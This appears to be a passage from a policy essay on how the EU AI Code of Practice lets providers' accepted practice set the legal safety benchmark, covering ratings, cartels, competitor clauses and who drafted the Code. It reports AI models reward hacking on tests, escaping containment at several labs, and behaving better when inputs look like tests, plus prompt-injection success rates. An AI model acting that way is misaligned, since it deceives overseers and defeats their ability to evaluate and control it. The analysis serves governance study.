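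The grades also depend on the experts' judgement, since each expert decided how to weigh the indicators. Some companies probably got lower grades because they didn't answer the institute's survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists Mistral AI, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek as the companies that did not respond. Mistral AI objected that the index doesn't suit a developer of open models. It must give the AI Office a framework because it signed the Code, but it hasn't published the document, so outsiders can't give it credit for it.

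The index partly updates SaferAI's scores for the frameworks themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause.

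### How often the models cheat

Tests of the models avoid the problem of written promises, though they measure only the result, not how a company manages risk. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publicly compares models on 17 such tests. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

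TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends a cheating rate "very close to 0%", because agents get so many chances to cheat in a day's work that even a small rate adds up.

A company can lead on one danger and trail on another. Google DeepMind has the worst result on cheating, but two of its other models did best against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. NVIDIA helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the 17 tests, but this does not seem to have skewed the results in its favor.

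The figures depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, measures cheating with its own test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best on it, cheating 11% of the time, and that the runner-up, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. Grok came last with 78%. Claude's rate was nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test, but the two organisations set different tasks and may not have tested the same versions. Providers would have to agree on how to measure cheating before they could agree on an acceptable rate.

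## How can a benchmark set by providers stay low or fall?

The typical provider's written commitments are far below the best in the industry, and a legal benchmark that depends on what providers accept won't necessarily close the gap. Providers may all be mistaken. A company may avoid a costly safeguard because adopting it could help make it compulsory, or drop one because a rival does without it. Companies may even agree to do no more than the law requires, as five German carmakers once did.

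### A whole industry can comply and still be unsafe

Suppose the law requires each provider to have safeguards at least as strong as those its competitors accept, and somebody can score safeguards from 0 to 100. The providers would all comply if they all scored 70, but also if they all scored 20. The rule can catch a company that lags behind the others, but it sets no lower limit for the group. If every provider cut its safeguards by ten points on the same day, those that complied before would still comply.

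The Code is somewhat better than this, because providers must believe a practice is the best and not merely follow it. But that requirement doesn't help if they sincerely overrate a weak method, which is easy to do when the alternative is expensive. If the AI Office never used its power to find an accepted practice unsuitable, the standard would be entirely circular.

The Hugging Face hack and the similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta suggest that several leading companies can have the same weakness at once. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. The three companies may have used different procedures, and it is unclear whether any of them counted as accepted practice. Still, a regulator who measured OpenAI's containment against Anthropic's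 and Meta's would have been using two other systems that models could escape.

Even a sincere and well-informed consensus may not be enough, because the best known method can be too weak for the risk. Safety tests, for instance, become less informative if a model behaves better when its input looks like a test. A company that uses the best accepted test would then be following best practice but would still have weak evidence that its model is safe.

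### Why a company might hold back a costly safeguard

In August 2026 OpenAI quantified the extra computing power needed for its new monitoring system, which checks every token (a fragment of text that a model processes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, the system adds about 20% to the computing power required. A company that adopts such monitoring voluntarily can stop if it turns out to be useless, but stopping is much harder to defend once the practice has become a legal benchmark.

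A hypothetical market with five identical providers shows how this could discourage a company from adopting such a measure. Some customers prefer a provider that monitors its models. Their business is worth a total of $60 million a year, which they divide evenly among the providers with monitoring, or among all five if none has it. Monitoring costs each provider $14 million a year.

| Providers with monitoring | Income for each from these customers | Left after the cost of monitoring |
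|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $46 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $16 million |
| 3 | $20 million | $6 million |
| 4 | $15 million | $1 million |
| 5 | $12 million | −$2 million |

As long as any provider has monitoring, providers without it earn nothing from these customers. If the law doesn't interfere, four providers adopt monitoring, because the fourth gains $1 million by doing so and a fifth would lose $2 million.

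Now suppose that monitoring becomes compulsory for all five providers once three accept it, and that using it counts as accepting it. The first two adopt it as before. The third can no longer expect to earn $6 million, because its adoption would bind the other two and all five would then lose $2 million. It therefore stays out and earns nothing. Adoption stops at two providers instead of four, even though the rule was meant to spread the safeguard.

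The two pioneers also have a reason to keep other providers from adopting monitoring, since a third adopter would turn their $16 million profit into a loss. They might keep their method secret, or call it experimental so that nobody could cite it as the accepted best. The table leaves out the effects on everyone except the providers. If monitoring at each provider prevented $30 million of harm to the public every year, society would be better off if all five had it.

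If the customers were worth $75 million, each provider would still make $1 million with monitoring compulsory everywhere, and the third would go ahead. Companies in this example hold back only if a measure costs them more than it earns once everyone has it, but those are the measures for which a legal duty is most useful. A company also has to know that it would be the third. The Code doesn't set the number of adopters that makes a measure compulsory, so a real company could only guess whether its own decision would do so, which probably weakens the incentive to hold back.

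A company doing this would be hard to catch, because it could always give another reason for not adopting a safeguard. Direct evidence from the AI industry is lacking, but there is better evidence that companies keep their legal duties separate from their ambitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. OpenAI covers practices that go beyond the law in a separate document, its *Preparedness Framework*.

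Anthropic similarly keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework and covers SB 53 and other laws in separate documents. Both companies have an innocent reason for this, since the laws define catastrophic risk differently from their own policies. But keeping the documents separate also lets a company do more than the law requires without making the extra effort a promise that California can enforce.

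### When a leader gains from a higher standard

A company that can meet a standard cheaply may want it to stay voluntary. Suppose that two of the five providers have monitoring, and that one of them, Provider A, can run it for $4 million instead of $14 million. Provider A earns $30 million from customers who care about monitoring, which leaves a profit of $26 million. If a third provider accepts the measure and it becomes compulsory, that income falls to $12 million, because these customers no longer have a reason to prefer Provider A.

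However, three rivals must now pay $14 million each for a measure they previously did without. They may raise their prices or release their next models later. If Provider A wins more than $6 million of other business from each, it more than makes up the $18 million it lost and should campaign for the measure. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

Self-interest can raise a benchmark as well as hold it down, because companies can benefit from leading on safety. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, mentions a "trust premium" that attracts customers, partners and staff. It adds that a company that moves early may have more influence over how regulators write the rules.

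A leader will favour the safeguards it can provide cheaply, which may not be the ones that protect the public best. A standard built around monitoring, for example, would suit a company that runs its models on its own computers. A developer that lets anyone download its models can't monitor them in the same way and might have to leave the market, even if it had found another way to make them safe. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a leader is campaigning for safety or for market share, and it could easily be doing both.

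### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards or accept more risk because a competitor's model is less safe. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks they counted in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft and Amazon do this only in general terms, by asking how much a model adds to what other tools already offer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind make the comparison more specifically. Their newest texts include Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026.

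| Framework | How rivals' models count | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | It must rigorously confirm the facts, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, the misuse risk added by its own release is "likely low"; its security may be adequate if it matches that of comparable models | The company must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
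| Anthropic, July 2026 | It may justify going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' models already pose | It must explain the comparison in a risk report; its board and the trust that oversees it must approve if the argument plays a major role |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" level only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model" | Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this |

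The reasons for these clauses are better than they may appear. OpenAI argues that another company's unsafe release could raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. A strict filter on OpenAI's model will not stop someone who can get help with a weapon from another model. Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and says some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies provide them.

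Anthropic is most concerned about pausing. It argues that if one company paused development to work on safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because a malicious user can switch to another model. Williams and colleagues point out that harm to users' mental health, for example, is likely to rise with the number of people who use a risky model, so a second risky model adds to the harm. Two models with different strengths can also do more damage together than either alone. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. For release decisions, it lists other companies' models as a consideration for misuse, but not for the risk that a model might act against its maker's intentions. For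 security, it allows the comparison in both cases.

To use such a clause responsibly, a company has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Companies find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't established whether the model required stronger protections, and it applied them as a precaution. Anthropic would know much less about a competitor's model, since competitors keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. If a company overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it may relax its own safeguards when it shouldn't.

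OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer prevents it from becoming the worst in the industry but still allows its safeguards to weaken considerably. If three careful companies have safeguards that score 80 and a newcomer releases a comparable model that scores 30, all three could drop to 31 and still be more protective. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should rule out most of that drop, but OpenAI judges what is meaningful, and small increases compound. If a company considers a 5% increase in risk too small to matter, ten such increases raise the risk by 63%.

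Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. European transport rules do use a comparison, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

Anthropic's policy also contains commitments that could raise its standards. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to do so, although it won't necessarily delay a release. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably advanced model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

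If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic also commits to match or exceed them, and to delay if it has to. A single competitor without strong measures releases Anthropic from this commitment, which gives the least careful company a lot of influence. Under the policy, Anthropic may still pause in other situations, and it keeps some protections regardless of what others do, including its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

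These clauses matter more when the legal standard depends on industry practice. If the AI Office treats providers' conduct as evidence of what they accept, each company that relaxes a safeguard because of a rival makes it easier for the next one to argue that the weaker practice is normal. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the Code allows a company to compare itself with competitors when it sets safety mitigations. They argue that the approach needs much more analysis and public discussion before anyone accepts it as a best practice.

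### Commitments that companies have weakened

Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

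The 2026 version replaced that promise with plans Anthropic expects to carry out by itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

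Anthropic weakened its promise because it feared that if a careful developer paused, reckless ones might take the lead. It acknowledges in its current policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises.

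There is also a case for the new policy. A promise to pause protects nobody if the company would probably abandon it under pressure, and the new policy adds duties that outsiders can check more easily. For instance, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, although it no longer commits to act on that information.

Some of Anthropic's earlier changes were smaller and had more technical reasons. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its main rounds of tests from three months to six. It had completed its latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026), and it argued that frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard had to withstand, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users who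 got past its safeguards. Both changes made the policy easier to meet, although the reasons for them are plausible.

OpenAI narrowed its own framework in April 2025 by dropping persuasion from the main risks. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and required solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this decision and the new clause on rivals. A year later, OpenAI partly filled the gap by including manipulation in the framework it wrote to meet its legal duties in Europe and the United States, although it calls its approach to the subject exploratory.

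In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind stated that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues found that the company deleted this sentence in September but kept other comparisons with rivals. In April 2026, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks. The newsletter frontierrisk welcomed this change in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

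Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding if a company doesn't publish its changes and reasons. Anthropic publishes a list of changes, which makes its retreats easier to find than those of less open companies.

A benchmark that depends on providers' practice can fall when a provider backs away from a safety commitment, even for good reasons. In 2025, a regulator could have cited Anthropic's promise to pause as evidence of what a leading provider accepted. Now Anthropic's lawyers could cite the company's explanation of why no provider should make such a promise alone.

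OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face hack is the best counterexample. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's tighter safeguards to the hack and to preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the highest level of danger for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The company paused training for about two weeks and kept its largest planned training runs on hold. It also required new monitoring when training its most capable models and began rewriting the framework. OpenAI said that it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

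OpenAI took these precautions without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but only after a serious incident. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that only weeks before it acted, the company had disbanded the team that assessed the most extreme risks and divided most of that work among other teams. A company can tighten some practices while loosening others, so a single trend line for the industry would be misleading.

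### The carmakers who agreed not to clean better

Companies can also hold a standard down by explicit agreement. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) concerned five German carmakers: Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche. It covered their conduct from June 2009 to October 2014, when they were developing systems that remove harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting urea, sold as AdBlue. A car carries the urea in a separate tank, which the driver or a garage has to refill.

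Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers* reproduces the Commission's finding that for over five years they colluded to avoid competing on "cleaning better than what is required by law", although they had the technology. They didn't need to agree openly on dirtier exhaust. DieselNet, a trade information service, explains that they agreed on the size of the urea tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and how much urea an average car would use.

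Those figures largely determine how much a car can clean its exhaust. A hypothetical 16-litre tank that must last 16,000 kilometres allows one litre of urea per 1,000 kilometres. A company that wanted cleaner exhaust would need more urea, and so a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Once the companies had settled these figures, each could be fairly sure that no other would attract customers with a much cleaner car.

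The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case*. The Commission had never before prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or division of markets, and it reduced the fines by 20%. According to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*, Volkswagen objected that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as an antitrust violation for the first time. BMW stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that the companies had manipulated emissions tests.

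The carmakers' offence was to remove competition over how far to go beyond what the law required. The Commission accepted some other forms of cooperation between them, such as the joint development of software for dosing AdBlue, according to the announcement reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. It also dropped a second accusation, about particle filters for petrol cars, because it lacked evidence.

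Frontier AI has some of the conditions that made this cartel possible. A few companies dominate the market, their technical staff meet regularly, and some safeguards are expensive. The equivalent of agreeing on small urea tanks might be agreeing to cap the share of computing power used for monitoring, or to describe outside reviews as premature. No such agreement between AI companies has come to light. The case doesn't suggest that technical meetings are suspicious in themselves.

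In one respect, an AI cartel of this kind could do more damage. The carmakers had no power over the legal limit on emissions, so their agreement affected only how far below it they kept their emissions. Under the Code, providers could also influence the legal minimum if they agreed not to go beyond a modest safeguard and all called it the best. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a regulator can easily measure a car's nitrogen oxide emissions without the manufacturer's help but may need a provider's help to assess a safeguard.

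Providers could also reach the same result without breaking the law. Competition law prohibits agreements and coordination, but it doesn't prohibit each company from watching its rivals and independently deciding not to be the first to pay for a safeguard.

### When safety talks look like collusion

Honest cooperation on safety also carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The plaintiffs regard the companies' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had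 said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

The plaintiffs' theory has some logic, because a joint slowdown would restrict technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did, and customers might wait longer for better products. But the purpose is very different, since the carmakers had agreed to protect the public less. Public statements by several executives in favour of the same policy also don't prove that their companies have agreed on anything. Companies may ask the government for a rule that binds all of them, which is safer than arranging a slowdown in private.

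In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems sensible for safety too. A broad exemption for safety talks could protect companies that agree on a minimum safety standard, but also companies that agree on a maximum. Guidance could distinguish the two, for instance by stating that providers may share test methods and agree on a minimum as long as each remains free to do more.

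Legal uncertainty can keep the benchmark low. If lawyers advise providers not to discuss which safeguards work best, the providers will find it harder to reach a consensus, and the AI Office will find it harder to show that one exists. OpenAI has asked for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Setting those baselines requires agreement, and a meeting attended by a public authority, with published minutes, would be easier to defend than a private one.

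### What pushes the benchmark up

Reputation is probably the quickest pressure on a company. Public ratings come with specific demands. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, the Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises on safety. A poor grade does a company little direct harm, but staff, journalists and regulators read it. Reputational pressure doesn't always succeed, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even though bad publicity was predictable. It also works only on practices that outsiders can see.

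Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A business that lets an AI agent handle its email has a strong reason to choose one that resists hidden instructions, because an attack would harm the business. It has much less reason to pay extra for a filter against biological weapons, because a biological attack would mostly harm other people. Customers are therefore likely to raise standards for reliability faster than standards for the catastrophic risks that the Code and SB 53 address.

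Companies can be liable for harm to other people, and under EU product liability law, following industry practice is no defence. But the victim has to show that a defect in the model caused the injury. The worst disasters could also cause more damage than the company could pay for with everything it owns. Beyond that point, the threat of a larger award no longer affects the company's decisions, so liability gives it the weakest incentive to prevent these disasters.

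The Code also puts pressure on providers that doesn't depend on money. Its standard for evaluations follows the forefront of research, so a university team can raise that standard by publishing a better method, even if providers object. The five providers in the illustration couldn't keep such a method optional by refusing to adopt it. They would have a better chance of keeping a safeguard such as monitoring optional, because mitigations need only be "appropriate".

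## Who has no say in the definition?

Under the Code, only providers of models with systemic risk count in determining what the industry accepts as best practice. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed its duties would fall on "only about 5-15 providers". A majority of that group would be between three and eight companies.

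The chairs had a sensible reason for wanting a small group, since they thought the duties should apply only at the frontier. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to narrow the category, for instance by updating the threshold. But the category also determines whose opinion counts towards best practice. If the Commission raises the threshold, the companies that drop out lose their say along with their duties. Otherwise, more and more companies well behind the leaders will help to define best practice.

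### Who is outside, and what they know

| Group | What it may know that providers don't |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | How several companies' models compare on the same test |
| Academic researchers | Whether a method still works when people with no product to sell repeat the experiment |
| Government AI institutes | Classified information about weapons and attackers |
| Companies that build on the models | How a model behaves inside a bank's or hospital's software |
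| Smaller and open-model providers | How safeguards hold up once anyone can modify the model, and which precautions a small company can afford |
| Civil society organisations | Harms to rights and communities that technical tests miss |
| People exposed to the harms | What a failure would cost them, and how much risk they would tolerate |

Some of those on this list would not push for more safety. A bank wants a reliable model, but it also wants a cheap one that rarely refuses requests. A small provider may oppose a safeguard because copying it would be expensive. If the AI Office counted their opinions too, the standard for best practice could become weaker.

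Excluding government institutes is harder to justify. The chairs point out that Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone who moves from Anthropic to the institute still knows as much about safeguards, and may learn things about attackers that Anthropic doesn't know. But that person no longer helps form the opinion that defines the best safeguards.

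ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in drafting the code, argues in its assessment *GPAI Code of Practice* that emerging best practices in AI safety often leave out fundamental rights or treat them as a purely technical matter. It also objects to companies deciding which systemic risks are acceptable, because these risks affect society as a whole. Although the people exposed to the harms have the strongest claim to a say in that decision, they have the least influence over it because many of them aren't the providers' customers.

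### Companies that haven't signed

The European Commission's list of signatories had 21 names in September 2026. They range from Amazon, Google and OpenAI to small European developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February and noted that Meta and the Chinese developers were missing. The total can change because companies may withdraw at any time and new signatures can take a while to appear.

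Meta probably still has a say, since the glossary includes providers that have not signed. It uses the AI Act's definitions, under which a provider is a company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese company should therefore count if it offers Europeans a model with systemic risk, even as a free download, but not if it sells only in China.

Oddly, this lets Meta help set a standard for commitments it has refused to make. But if only signatories counted, a company could remove its opinion from the total by withdrawing, and even fewer companies would determine the consensus.

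The AI Office may find it easier than expected to learn what these other companies think. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't adhere to the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the provider's measures with the Code's. A company that completes one has to list the Code's measures it doesn't use, and perhaps explain why. A signatory's framework may be much vaguer about what the company considers best.

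### What the AI Act says about drafting

Outsiders had some say in drafting the Code, but they have none in defining best practice now that the Code applies. A charity that persuaded the drafters to add a risk in 2025 changed the text for every signatory. It still cannot help decide which safeguard against that risk is best, because the glossary leaves that question to providers.

Even in the drafting, the law did not treat everyone equally. Article 56(3) of the AI Act, as Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises it, lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models, along with the relevant national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders, such as downstream providers (companies that build on someone else's model) and independent experts, "may support the process". The invitation extends to providers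 of all general-purpose models, a much larger group than the one whose opinion now counts. The article lists independent experts among the supporters, although independent experts ended up writing the Code.

Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news service MLex, told Jahangir for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (2025) that the European Parliament had pushed to involve these other groups. The AI Office had a legal basis for treating providers differently, but the Act did not require it to meet them separately.

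### A thousand participants and a smaller room

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online meeting that opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced separate meetings in which providers would talk directly with the chairs during each of the four drafting rounds. The Commission said it was holding these meetings because the Code is mainly addressed to providers, and it promised to share high-level minutes with all participants.

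Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated how this worked. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list for the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes. For their own meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where participants could vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and wrote down names from the screen to look for allies.

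Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights group Article 19, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the criticism. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), its spokesperson said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for providers only. The Commission would have been more convincing if it had defended the difference by arguing that the companies have to carry out the commitments and that Article 56 gives them a special role. The chairs say the chapter came out of several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts,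 and involved difficult trade-offs.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. That was true by number of organisations, but a company that can question the chairs directly for an afternoon probably has more influence than an organisation whose question comes eleventh in an online vote.

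Chatham House found that civil society groups were divided. Some accused the drafters and the AI Office of giving American technology companies privileged access, while others praised the openness of the process but struggled with its speed and the technical knowledge it required.

### What the access achieved

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to make assessing "large-scale, illegal discrimination" optional. The third draft did so. In the final text, the drafters dropped the two-tier list that had made this possible, a change ALLAI welcomed. Signatories must now consider discrimination when they compile their list of possible risks, but it is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), so the companies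 still got most of what they wanted.

The final weeks are more troubling. ALLAI says several closed-door workshops with providers followed the open rounds of feedback, and Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* says a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute and risk provisions to be weakened.

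The definition of best practice, which was missing from the European Commission's third draft, also dates from this period. Participants could comment on that draft until 30 March 2025, so most of them probably had no chance to object to the definition before publication. That doesn't show that a company proposed it, since the chairs may have wanted a simple way to describe the level that the state of the art has to exceed. The chairs have agreed to keep drafting details confidential until July 2030.

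The best reply to the charge that companies wrote their own rules is that independent experts drafted the code. The Commission appointed 13 of them, mostly academics, as chairs and vice-chairs. They did not need the participants' consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most companies disliked. In July 2025, civil society seemed to Bertuzzi "mildly happy" with the result, and providers seemed the least happy of all. But the chairs knew that a voluntary code would achieve little if the main companies refused to sign it, which gave providers leverage no other group had.

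The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 about Wavestone, which had won a partner award from Microsoft, and Intellera, which belongs to Accenture. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. The consultants did not draft the text, but a summary can omit inconvenient comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic.

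### The signatories' taskforce

Since February 2026, companies have used the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. Only signatories can join, and most have, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). The AI Office chairs the meetings and calls them at least once a year. Members may comment on draft guidance, but the Office must still hold its usual public consultations.

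The taskforce may gather views from third parties, but this does not give them a right to attend its meetings. Outsiders can read the list of members and high-level summaries of the meetings, with commercial secrets removed. They might learn from a summary that members discussed a safeguard, but not which companies thought it was the best available.

The taskforce's membership doesn't match the group in the glossary either. Signatories that have no model with systemic risk can join and speak, but their opinions don't count towards best practice. Meta and the Chinese developers can't join unless they sign, even though their opinions may count. If all the members agreed on a safeguard, the AI Office would have good evidence of what providers accept, but it would still have to ask the companies outside the taskforce.

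The AI Office can also use the meetings to influence the companies. The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered clauses that let a company accept more risk because a competitor has released something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office told members to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Several leading providers have such clauses, so the Office evidently did not consider common practice good enough. No evaluator or consumer group had a seat at the meeting to argue for a stricter position.

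Outsiders also have no guaranteed part in changing the Code. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, share any update with the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. The chairs recommended that the reviews include independent experts and other stakeholders. In its response, *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS asks the Commission to work with civil society and academics on updates and to end the closed-door process with industry.

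### Who writes Europe's AI standards

A harmonised standard could one day replace the Code. CEN and CENELEC write their standards for high-risk AI in a joint committee called JTC21, whose membership gives an idea of who would help write such a standard. The committee doesn't publish a list of members, and its rules forbid participants from revealing one another's identities.

For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct the list of JTC21 members. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC21, added people whom others described as members, and checked sources such as speakers' profiles. They found 143 people.

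| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The sample is incomplete because the researchers could not confirm everyone's membership, and the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias, but consultants may be more likely than trade unionists to list their committee work on LinkedIn. If there were exactly 200 members and everyone missing from the sample came from outside business, companies and consultancies would make up 39% instead of 55%. That is an extreme assumption, and the Commission itself acknowledged that industry is in the majority. It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards and said civil society was better represented than in standards for other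 safety laws.

Large companies have a greater advantage than a count of people shows, because national delegations vote on draft standards and a multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three delegations. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions in a meeting, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Delegates must present the position agreed by their national committee, but industry members make up more than half of the French and British committees, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society.

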